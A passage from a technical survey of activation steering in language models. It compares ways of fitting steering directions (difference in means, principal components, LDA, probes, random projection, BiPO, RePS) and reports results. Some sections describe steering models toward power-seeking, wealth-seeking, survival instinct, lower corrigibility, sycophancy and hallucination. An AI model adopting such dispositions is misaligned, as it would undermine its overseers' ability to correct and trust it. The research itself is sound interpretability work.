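The numerator is the squared length of the difference in means. The denominator adds Tr Σ⁺, the variance of the positive activations summed over all dimensions, to Tr Σ⁻, the same quantity for the negative activations. If the mean difference has length 3 and the two class variances sum to 45, the ratio is 9 / 45 = 0.2. Halving the variances would double it to 0.4. Multiplying every activation by the same number would leave the ratio unchanged, which makes it easier to compare between layers than the raw distance.

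They then correlated each measure with steerability, treating every combination of dataset and layer as one observation:

| Measure | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Mean alignment | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
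| Intrinsic dimension | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the two sets of activations after a random projection to fewer dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences spread over. Neither measure beat the signal-to-noise ratio on any model, and both are harder to compute.

The ratio's correlation, pooled across models, was still 0.74 after controlling separately for layer and for dataset, so it does not arise solely because some layers or datasets are easier to steer.

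However, part of the relationship may come from vector length, because Bhattarai and Alhanai left each vector at its original length, and a longer vector raises both the ratio and the slope. As a check, they correlated steerability with the ratio's numerator alone on the persona datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was −0.03, compared with 0.70 for the full ratio. The full ratio also correlated more strongly on four of the other five models, all except Qwen 3 4B, so vector length cannot be the whole explanation.

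### Does the ratio track the right direction?

Nobody knows the true direction for agreeableness in a real model, so Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known one. Following the linear representation hypothesis, each activation was a weighted sum of the target direction, v₀, and 20 to 120 directions that stood for unrelated concepts. Positive examples contained slightly more v₀ on average than negative ones. In each of 6,000 runs, the researchers drew 400 pairs, computed the difference in means and measured its cosine similarity with v₀.

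This cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.90 with mean alignment. The ratio correlated only weakly with the number of unrelated concepts active at once (−0.33), and not with how much the directions overlapped (−0.01). This suggests that the ratio predicts steerability because it measures how well the examples recover the underlying direction.

But Bhattarai and Alhanai drew the unrelated concepts in their artificial data in the same way for both sides, so only the target differed systematically. In a real set where every positive answer was (A), the letter could separate the two sides cleanly and give a high ratio and high agreement for the wrong direction. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that the vector captures the intended behaviour, though a low one is a good reason to rework the contrast set or try another layer.

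The results on real models are also only correlations. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether changing a set's separation changes its steerability, so a third property could drive both. Their evidence covers multiple-choice questions and difference-in-means vectors in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the ratio might predict less about free text or much larger models.

### Which behaviours proved steerable

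Bas and Novak tested free text, steering Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours. GPT-4.1 graded how strongly the responses showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100, and graded the same model when it received a prompt instead:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
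| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Writing styles, the fifth category, gave mixed results: steering worked for double spacing but often failed for capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the knowledge that a role needs. A vector might make a model sound like a scientist without supplying the facts of Curie's life. The poor result for public figures is the most reliable finding, because they also came last in a separate search over steering strengths. The other rankings are less reliable. In that search, archetypes and writing styles peaked higher than personality traits, but the table suggests the opposite order for archetypes and personality traits. The grades also measure the level of a trait rather than its change from the unsteered model, so a model that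 is already agreeable would score well on agreeableness whatever the vector did.

Steering also scored lower than prompting on coherence, averaging 49.3 across all trials compared with about 88, and on relevance to the question, averaging 44.0 compared with about 80.

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of positive and negative examples and the steered trait score. This seems to contradict Bhattarai and Alhanai, but Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the scatter within each side. Their measure resembles the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio, and that numerator alone also predicted nothing on Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is rough, because Bas and Novak describe the separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another. Until someone tests the full ratio on generated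 text, it seems wise to use it to filter contrast sets and not to predict what the model will write.

### How many examples

The signal-to-noise ratio also gives a rough idea of how much data a direction needs. In the example above, the true mean difference has a squared length of 9 and the variances sum to 45. Averaging n independent pairs leaves a random error with a squared length of about 45/n. With five pairs, this is 9, so the error is as long as the signal. If the error is roughly perpendicular to the true direction, as random errors in many dimensions tend to be, then

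cosine similarity with the true direction ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × ratio))

| Pairs | Ratio of 0.2 | Ratio of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

This estimate treats the two examples in a pair as unrelated. In a well-matched pair, the two examples share much of their variation, which cancels in the subtraction, so well-matched pairs should need fewer examples than the table shows.

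Braun and colleagues found that vectors from random samples of 5 to 30 activations varied widely, while samples of 200 to 500 gave almost the same vector each time, with cosine similarities above 0.99. In *VSPO* (2026), a vector for expertise improved quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and only a little after that. Bas and Novak found that about 10 examples were enough to capture a direction, but a vector fitted on 100 or more could be applied more strongly before the text lost coherence. They illustrate this with only one behaviour, a vegan persona.

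*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered reasoning models that often failed to finish their answers after researchers removed many of their weights. Fifty examples per side were enough to fit the steering vector. On a set of programming problems, one of these models finished 34.2 percent of its answers without steering. With steering, it finished between 52.9 and 57.6 percent, whether the vector was fitted on 50 examples per side, 100 or the full set.

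Adding more examples reduces only random error. If 90 percent of the positive examples concern one topic, ten times as many examples with the same imbalance will give a more precise estimate of the same biased vector.

### Four pairs written by GPT-6 Astra

A recent case used only four pairs. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights without training. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

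The small model's main problem was repetition. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reports that 93 percent of the model's MATH-500 answers hit the 32,768-token limit without a conclusion. Astra wrote four short passages of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight through the small model, averaged the activations at one layer over the tokens in each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a loop direction. This took 15 minutes. Astra then spent about eight hours working out which weights to edit and by how much.

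Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is a form of activation steering. In two layers, Astra changed the matrix that writes the feed-forward part's output to the residual stream. For each token, the effect is

h′ = h + (s·m)u

where u is the loop direction, m is the feed-forward part's internal vector for that token, and s holds the numbers that define the edit. The product s·m is a single number that plays the role of the steering strength, but it varies with the token's own activations. The direction itself made a difference: in an early version of the edit, removing the loop direction from those two layers' outputs raised accuracy on training problems from about 9 to 33 percent, while a control with a random direction reached only 12.5 percent.

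Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short synthetic pairs gave a substantially more effective direction than the small model's real outputs. Barry's comparison shows a smaller advantage. He kept the layers the same, used one automatic method to choose the weight changes, and varied only the source of the direction:

| Source of the direction | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | IFEval (following instructions) |
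|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's four pairs | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| The model's own outputs | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

Astra's direction was about four points better on mathematics than the one fitted on real outputs, and slightly worse at following instructions. The gain may come from how the two sets were built. Both sides of each of Astra's pairs covered the same reasoning, so they differed mainly in repetition. In the real outputs, Barry took looping tokens from deep inside a loop and productive tokens from well before one started, so the two sides also differed in their position in the text and probably in what they discussed. Real outputs still gave most of the benefit without anyone writing examples, so they are a reasonable fallback when a behaviour is hard to imitate in a few sentences.

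## Fitting a direction from averages, components and classifiers

The quickest ways to fit a direction need only one pass of the model over the contrast set. The researcher stores the activations at one layer and applies ordinary statistics to them, without computing gradients through the model. Different methods can give very different directions from the same activations.

### Difference in means

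The most common choice is the difference in means,

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ⁻ that of the negative ones. If the examples come in pairs, v is also the average of the pair differences. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues pooled every token of every text, so longer texts counted for more, and then scaled v to length 1.

Im and Li offer a theoretical argument for this method: no other vector comes closer, in squared error, to turning each negative activation into its positive partner. The proof is short. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and μ the average of these differences. For any candidate v,

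dᵢ − v = (dᵢ − μ) + (μ − v)

Squaring the right-hand side produces a cross term, 2(dᵢ − μ)·(μ − v), which averages to zero over the pairs because dᵢ − μ does. This leaves

average of |dᵢ − v|² = average of |dᵢ − μ|² + |μ − v|²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = μ.

This result concerns averages and doesn't establish much about behaviour. It holds for any contrast set, however badly chosen, and the smallest possible error may still be large. In the earlier example with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), the best vector leaves an average squared error of 9, compared with 10 for no steering. Squared error also weights every dimension equally, although later layers may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others. The proof covers only negative examples steered at a strength of 1, so it guarantees nothing for positive examples or other strengths.

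A few unusually long differences can dominate the average. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) divides each difference by its length before summing, so every pair has the same influence on the direction.

### Principal components

The top principal component is the unit vector w that maximises wᵀΣw, the variance of the activations along w, where Σ is their covariance matrix. In the simplest version of this method, the researcher subtracts the average from the activations of the positive examples and takes their top component. This requires no negative examples, but it works only if the concept is what varies most among texts that contain it.

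Linear artificial tomography (LAT), from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering, uses differences between activations instead. In AxBench's version, the researcher pairs the activations at random, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales every difference to length 1 and takes the top principal component. About half the pairs contain one positive and one negative example, so the gap between the groups adds to the variance, but so does everything else that varies between texts.

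Suppose the two groups' averages are 2 units apart on the first coordinate, with a variance of 1 within each group. The second coordinate tracks text length, has a variance of 4 and has nothing to do with the concept. Across all the examples, the first coordinate has a variance of 2 (1 within the groups and 1 from the gap between them). The top component is therefore the second coordinate, at right angles to the concept. LAT would also pick the second coordinate, but the difference in means would be (2, 0), which points along the concept.

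Another version always subtracts the negative example from its positive partner. This creates a problem because standard software subtracts the average before computing components, and here the average is the difference in means. Im and Li describe the extreme case, where every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The difference in means recovers that vector exactly, but the paired differences don't vary, so they have no top component.

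*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a variant that avoids this. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves plus and minus half their difference. These average to zero, so subtracting the average removes nothing. A component's sign is also arbitrary, since w and −w fit equally well. *EasySteer* flips w if the positive group's average projection on it is lower than the negative group's.

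### Classifiers

Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, estimates the probability that an activation h comes from a positive example as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts w and b to make the true labels as likely as possible. The researcher then steers with w. If training starts from w = 0 with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first gradient step points along the difference in means. Later steps can turn away from it, so the direction depends on how long the training runs. The length of w also gives no indication of how far to push. Im and Li followed an earlier convention and set it to the standard deviation of the activations along w.

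Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has a formula instead of a training run:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance within the groups. This w maximises (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw), the squared gap between the groups along w divided by the variance within them along w. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a particle-physics network, compares this with the criterion for the difference in means, (w·μ)² / (w·w). The only difference is that LDA penalises directions with high variance within the groups. If that variance is equal in every direction, the two methods give the same direction.

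### Why the best classifier can steer badly

Suppose a concept shifts the first of two coordinates by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The noise in each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.9. The difference in means is (2, 0), the true shift. For LDA, the inverse covariance is proportional to a matrix with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), so

w ∝ (1, −0.9)

The direction w is 42 degrees from the true shift but separates the two groups much better. The second coordinate carries no information about the concept, but it varies with most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels that shared noise and leaves a variance of only 0.19. With normally distributed noise and groups of equal size, classification accuracy rises from 84 percent along the first coordinate to 99 percent along w.

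Steering along w also shifts the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect. Raising the first coordinate by 2 means adding (2, −1.8), which leaves the average negative example 1.8 units too low on the second. This combination is very unusual because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together. Measured in standard deviations that account for the correlation, the average negative example is 4.6 from the centre of the positive group before steering and 4.1 after. Adding the difference in means instead moves it exactly to the centre.

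Logistic regression tends towards the same direction as LDA on data like these, so ordinary probes have the same problem. This would help explain why the AxBench probe was so good at detection but so poor at steering.

Overlapping concept vectors have a similar effect. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "happy". If the model's vectors for these overlap, an accurate cat probe must be at right angles to the happy vector, so that happy texts without cats don't trigger it. If the overlap is positive, adding that probe to an activation would make the text less happy as well as more about cats.

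A classifier is still useful for checking whether a model encodes a distinction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes activations that overlap heavily along the difference in means but that a linear classifier separates well, and uses LDA and logistic regression to look for such cases. If the classifier succeeds, the model encodes the distinction despite the overlap.

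LDA also needs far more data. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has about 1.28 million distinct entries, and 250 examples per side are too few even to make it invertible. The usual remedy is to add a constant γ to each diagonal entry, which moves the LDA direction closer to the difference in means. In the two-coordinate example, γ = 1 reduces the angle between the two from 42 to 24 degrees, and γ = 9 reduces it to 5.

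### What the choice of inner product changes

Lengths, angles and cosine similarities all depend on an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The dot product is the usual choice, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that training gives no reason to prefer it at the end of the network. There the model computes each token's logit as λ·γ, where λ is the final activation and γ is the token's output vector. Doubling the first coordinate of every γ and halving that of every λ would leave every logit unchanged. But it would change the cosine similarity between the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.6, because they would become (2, 1) and (2, −1).

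Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that steering vectors and probes respond in opposite ways to a change of coordinates. Doubling one coordinate of the activations doubles that coordinate of a steering vector but halves it in a probe, so that the probe still gives the same reading. A cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector is therefore meaningful only for a stated inner product. Principal components also need an inner product, because the direction with the most variance depends on the units of each coordinate, but the difference in means does not, because it changes in the same way as the activations.

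Cosine similarities can still describe a particular trained model, because that model has one particular set of coordinates. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers should check whether a pattern survives retraining before treating it as more general. The problem is worse for the query and key vectors inside attention, whose coordinates can be changed in almost any way without affecting the model's output. Those changes don't alter the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

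One way to choose an inner product is whitening, which multiplies activations by Σ^(−1/2) so that they vary equally in every direction. In a small digit-recognition experiment in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026), the variances along the principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. Whitening stops a few high-variance directions from dominating cosine similarities. If Σ is the covariance within the groups, LDA and the difference in means also give the same direction after whitening.

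Park and colleagues' causal inner product uses the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

The aim is to place concepts at right angles when they can vary independently. English versus French and male versus female are such a pair, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The formula rests on the assumption that a random vocabulary word's value on one such concept is statistically independent of its value on another. This assumption still allows a family of inner products, from which the researchers chose the simplest.

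The inner product can also turn a probe into a steering vector. Park and colleagues averaged differences between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", to get a direction that works as a probe on the final activation. Multiplying this direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the vector to add. In Llama 2 7B, they added the male-to-female vector after phrases such as "Long live the". This raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the logit of "King" relative to "king". At a strength of 0.4, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

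The evidence that this geometry reflects meaning is mixed. Across 27 concepts in Llama 2, most independent pairs were nearly perpendicular under both the causal inner product and the dot product. In Gemma 2B, only the causal inner product gave a sensible pattern. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this kind of orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including places where it should not. Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening can make them more so.

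Holding particular logit differences fixed also doesn't prevent side effects, because unrelated tokens can still gain probability. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) address this by steering in small steps. At each step they multiply the probe by the inverse covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current token probabilities, with a small constant added so that the inverse exists. In Gemma 3 4B, this changed the target concept and disturbed other tokens less than adding the probe directly did. Direct addition also often worked well when the direction was a difference in means. Both papers steer only the final activation, and it is unclear how well their geometry applies in the middle layers.

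### Im and Li's comparison

Im and Li compared four methods at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat on seven behaviours, including corrigibility, survival instinct and wealth-seeking. They chose each vector's strength from six values between 0.5 and 3 on validation questions, then tested it on held-out ones. For free text, they used strengths of 1 and −1, and GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 10. Averaging their results over the seven behaviours gives:

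| Measure | Difference in means | Component of pair differences | Component of all examples | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the behaviour, vector added (%) | 71 | 53 | 53 | 56 |
| Probability of the behaviour, vector subtracted (%) | 23 | 42 | 45 | 33 |
| Change where the model already favoured the behaviour (points) | −27 | −5 | −6 | +8 |
| Free text: grade with vector added minus grade with it subtracted | 1.09 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 1.65 |

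On multiple-choice questions, the difference in means worked best for every behaviour, both for increasing it and for decreasing it. In plots for corrigibility, the positive and negative examples differed along a line almost perpendicular to the principal components, which may explain why the components did badly.

Part of the gap may come from differences in vector length. The components had length 1, so a strength of 3 could shift activations by no more than 3 units, while the difference in means kept its natural length. Im and Li found that the classifier pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however, because the difference in means also did better in AxBench, where all these vectors had length 1.

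The free-text results are closer than Im and Li's summary suggests. The difference in means was best on four behaviours and logistic regression on three, but logistic regression had the larger average effect, mainly because of a 7.58-point change on corrigibility. The grades measured only the behaviour, not whether the text stayed coherent.

The third row of the table shows a risk of steering every input. When the model already favoured a behaviour, adding the difference in means made that behaviour less likely, and this held for all seven behaviours. The vector moves negative activations to where the positive ones are, so it moves positive activations past that region, perhaps to values that later layers rarely receive.

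### Random projection

Two groups of activations can have the same average and still differ in how widely they spread. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, published in June, try to use such differences without training anything. Their method, HiDRA, first maps each activation to a longer vector, σ(Ah). A is a matrix of random numbers with 8,192 or 16,384 rows, and σ leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a fraction such as 0.7. HiDRA computes the difference in means d in this larger space, adds it there and maps the result back:

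h′ = A⁺ σ⁻¹(σ(Ah) + αd)

where A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, reverses the multiplication by A.

Suppose activations are single numbers, with positive examples at 3 and −3 and negative examples at 1 and −1. Both averages are 0, so the ordinary difference in means is 0. If σ halves negative numbers, the positive examples become 3 and −1.5, with an average of 0.75, and the negative examples become 1 and −0.5, with an average of 0.25. The difference in means in the larger space is therefore 0.5, which reflects the wider spread of the positive examples.

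Adding that difference can move activations the wrong way. Suppose A has two rows, one that copies the activation and one that reverses its sign. An activation of 1 becomes (1, −1), which σ turns into (1, −0.5). Adding the difference, which is 0.5 in both places, gives (1.5, 0), and mapping back gives 0.75. Likewise, −1 becomes −0.75. Both have moved away from the positive examples at 3 and −3. Pham and colleagues prove that the larger space can separate the groups better, but as with the probe, better separation does not guarantee better steering, so HiDRA has to be justified by experiments.

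Pham and colleagues tested truthfulness with 81 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using about half to fit the vectors and half to score them. The main score multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones. In Llama 3 8B it was 34.9 without steering, 37.1 with an earlier method based on mean differences, and 39.1 with HiDRA. In Gemma 2 2B the scores were 38.5, 40.6 and 42.2, but the share of true answers fell from 70 to 62.5 percent under both steering methods, so the gain came from more informative answers. These gains are weak evidence because one answer changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points when there are only about 40 test questions, and because the researchers reported the best of 11 steering strengths without describing a separate validation set.

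They also tested Gemma 2 9B on six multiple-choice behaviours, with 50 questions each, and reported the better of two strengths for adding and for subtracting each vector. Without steering, the average probability of the target behaviour was 0.37. Adding either the HiDRA vector or the ordinary difference in means raised it to 0.62. Subtracting the ordinary vector lowered it to 0.23, and subtracting the HiDRA vector lowered it to 0.14, so on average HiDRA did better only at suppressing behaviours. HiDRA also uses extra memory and computation on every steered token.

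In a separate comparison, Pham and colleagues found that the difference in means generally steered better than LDA, with or without the random projection. They suggest that LDA does worse because estimating covariance reliably takes many more examples.

### Which method to try first

The difference in means is the sensible default for a labelled contrast set. It has no settings to tune, needs relatively few examples, and has the best record among these methods. If it moves many inputs the wrong way, a linear probe is a good second candidate, especially for free text or when many inputs already show the behaviour. The probe should get its own search over steering strengths because the length of its vector is arbitrary.

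Principal components make more sense when labels are missing or unreliable, but researchers should check that the component tracks the concept rather than text length or topic. With labelled pairs, subtracting each pair's midpoint before finding the top component is safer than using the top component of the raw differences. LDA is better suited to detection than to steering, and it needs enough examples to estimate the covariance. The causal inner product is worth trying for contrasts between single words, such as a change of verb ending or language, when the researcher can steer at the final layer.

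HiDRA is harder to recommend as a first choice. It might be worth the effort for suppressing a behaviour when subtracting the ordinary vector has too little effect. Another option then is to train a vector through the model, which takes more computation but fits the vector to the model's output instead of to the positions of its activations.

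## Fitting a direction by gradient descent

Gradient descent fits a steering vector directly to the model's output. The researcher runs the model with the vector added, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes the vector slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Methods based on averages, components or classifiers use only stored activations, so they don't take into account what the model writes when the vector is added.

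### The procedure

1. Freeze all the model's weights, so that training cannot change them.
2. Choose a layer and add a vector v to its activations, giving h′ = h + v. The vector often starts at zero.
3. Run the steered model on some training examples and compute a loss, a number that is lower when the output is closer to the desired one.
4. Work backwards through the later layers to find the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each number in v.
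5. Move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to step 3 with new examples.

Suppose an activation is h = (1, −1), and the later layers turn it into a logit difference m = h₁ + 2h₂ between a desired and an undesired answer. Without steering, m is −1 and the desired answer has a probability p of 0.27. We add a steering vector v to h, starting from v = 0, and use the loss −log p. The gradient with respect to v is −(1 − p) × (1, 2), or (−0.73, −1.46). A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives v = (0.37, 0.73), which raises p to 0.70. A second step gives v = (0.52, 1.04) and raises p to 0.83.

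In a real model the later layers are not linear, so the gradient's direction changes from step to step and from example to example. But the toy case does show a general problem. The loss approaches zero as v gets longer but never reaches it, so v would keep growing for as long as training continued. Researchers therefore need some way to control the vector's length.

### Raising the likelihood of desired answers

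The simplest loss needs only examples of the wanted behaviour. A vector trained this way is a supervised steering vector, and its loss is

L(v) = −Σₜ log pᵥ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the instruction, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired answer, and pᵥ is the steered model's probability. During training the model receives the correct earlier tokens at each position, not the ones it would have written itself.

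This loss penalises every token of the desired answer that has a low probability, whether or not the token relates to the behaviour. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. If another language model wrote all the desired answers, training may fit part of the vector to that model's style. The loss also doesn't measure the vector's effect on any other text.

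A common remedy is to penalise changes to the model's other predictions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trains vectors with a likelihood loss plus a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. One way to write such a loss is

L(v) + λ KL(p ‖ pᵥ)

where p is the unsteered model's distribution over the next token and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.23. If it leaves them alone, the divergence is zero.

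### ReFT-r1: one vector to detect and steer

ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced, trains a single vector w of length 1 for two jobs. Each token gets a reading, aᵢ = max(0, w·hᵢ), which should be high where the concept is present. The average of the k highest readings in the text becomes the steering strength s, so that

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + sw

and the loss is

L(w) = −Σₜ log p_w(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ × (sum of the readings outside the top k)

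If five tokens have readings of 6, 4, 1, 0 and 0, and k is 2, then the strength is 5 and the penalty is λ × 1. The penalty discourages a vector that gives moderate readings everywhere, because such a vector would be a poor detector. The researcher sets the strength by hand when steering new text.

ReFT-r1 sets the steering strength from its readings of the direction in the model's ordinary activations, so a direction absent from those activations has no steering effect during training. Training on the likelihood loss alone does not rule out such directions. On AxBench, ReFT-r1's steering score was more than twice that of the difference in means.

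### Preference objectives

A preference objective trains the vector to raise the probability of a desired answer relative to an undesired answer to the same question. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO).

Cao and colleagues began by criticising the averaged vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, which come from activations at an appended answer letter. They appended the letter for the option of secretly keeping some buried gold, added the averaged wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. It wrote "I cannot recommend that you claim the wealth without telling anyone." They argue that if the model does not go on to act as the letter implies, the activation at the letter may not represent the behaviour.

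BiPO uses complete written answers instead. For a desired answer T and an opposite answer O, the loss is

L(v) = −log σ(dβ [log(p_dv(T) / p(T)) − log(p_dv(O) / p(O))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), p is the unsteered model's probability for the whole answer, and p_dv is the probability after adding d × v. At each training step, d is randomly 1 or −1. When it is −1, the researcher subtracts the vector and the two answers swap roles, so the same vector has to work in both directions.

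Suppose adding v raises the log-probability of T from −40 to −36 and lowers that of O from −38 to −41. The bracket is then 4 − (−3) = 7. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.40, compared with 0.69 for no vector. A vector that raised both log-probabilities equally would leave the loss at 0.69, so style that the two answers share should mostly cancel out. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, a vector that lowered the log-probability of T by 3 and that of O by 10 would also give a loss of 0.40, even though it made the desired answer less likely.

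On Llama 2 7B Chat, Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade free-text answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed a behaviour:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Reduced helpfulness and honesty | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

The BiPO vectors had a wider range of effect than averaged ones on every persona tested. The hallucination vector also worked in both directions. Adding it made the model agree that NATO is a multinational rock band, and subtracting it made the model deny this. At strengths of 1 and −1, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed between 45.4 and 46.0 percent, compared with 45.9 percent without steering. This suggests that steering at those strengths does little damage, but the model's plainest statement of ambition, that it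 would "definitely want to become President", came at a strength of 2, which these scores don't cover.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, object to the comparison with the unsteered model. A programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very unlikely to begin with, and they argue that a loss tied to the original probabilities discourages changes that large. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), scores the steered model's probabilities on their own:

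Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |yᶜ|) log pᵥ(yᶜ) − (1 / |y|) log pᵥ(y)

Here yᶜ is an answer that contains the concept, y is an ordinary answer to the same instruction, and vertical bars denote length in tokens. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y) − log p(yᶜ), so concepts that the unsteered model rarely mentions get more weight.

A second term, Δ⁻, swaps the two answers and replaces addition with a one-sided projection:

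h′ = h − (max(0, h·v) / |v|²) v

This removes any positive component along v and leaves any negative component unchanged. After the removal, the ordinary answer should be the more likely one. The full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

Suppose an ordinary answer and an answer with the concept are each 50 tokens long, with unsteered log-probabilities of −50 and −80. Then β⁺ is 30. Raising the concept answer's log-probability by 0.1 per token adds 3 to Δ⁺, while lowering the ordinary answer's by the same amount adds 0.1. So for unlikely concepts, the addition half of RePS is close to a heavily weighted likelihood loss.

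### Keeping the length under control

BiPO limits the vector's length through β. In the example above, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would cut the loss to about 0.001, leaving almost no gradient to lengthen the vector further. A KL penalty also limits length, because longer vectors usually change more predictions.

AxBench instead scaled its vectors to length 1 and searched for a good strength after training. Its supervised steering vector averaged only 0.026, while Wu, Yu and colleagues averaged 0.65 with a vector trained on the same concepts with the same kind of likelihood loss. Unlike AxBench, they drew a random strength from a preset list at each training step, so the vector had to work at a range of strengths instead of relying on extrapolation from one. They found this also made training much more stable. They also searched for the best layer, learning rate and other settings, with 72 training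 runs for each combination of method and loss, so random strengths may not account for the whole improvement.

Another option is to train the strength α and the vector v as separate parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) analyses when this is stable. After one step, the change in the steering term αv is

Δ(αv) = v Δα + α Δv + Δα Δv

and training goes well when both α and v contribute to it. If α is 10 and v has length 1, a change of 0.1 in α moves the product by 0.1, and v needs to change by only 0.01 to match. If α starts at 100, the matching change in v is 0.001. A single learning rate for both could therefore let one of them do nearly all the learning.

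### The form of an edit and the way of estimating it

These results suggest separating the form of an intervention, such as a fixed vector or a low-rank map, from the procedure that estimates its parameters, although a method's name usually covers both. *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, a 2026 companion note by Hewitt, makes this distinction. The difference in means, BiPO and RePS can all produce a fixed vector, so a poor result from one of them doesn't necessarily show a limit of fixed vectors.

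Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) writes every form as h + δh. For a fixed vector, δh is the same for every input. In other forms it depends on h. LoReFT, for example, uses

h′ = h + α(hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ

where W₁ and W₂ are narrow matrices with r columns each. It reads r numbers from the activation and moves them to new values that themselves depend on the activation. LoRA makes a similar low-rank change to a weight matrix.

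These forms differ little in how much computation they add when the model runs. *On representation steering* estimates that a LoRA edit with r = 8 at one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model adds about 0.003 percent to the computation. The forms differ much more in how many values have to be estimated. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, a fixed vector at one layer has 2,304 values, while LoReFT with r = 4 at four layers has about 74,000.

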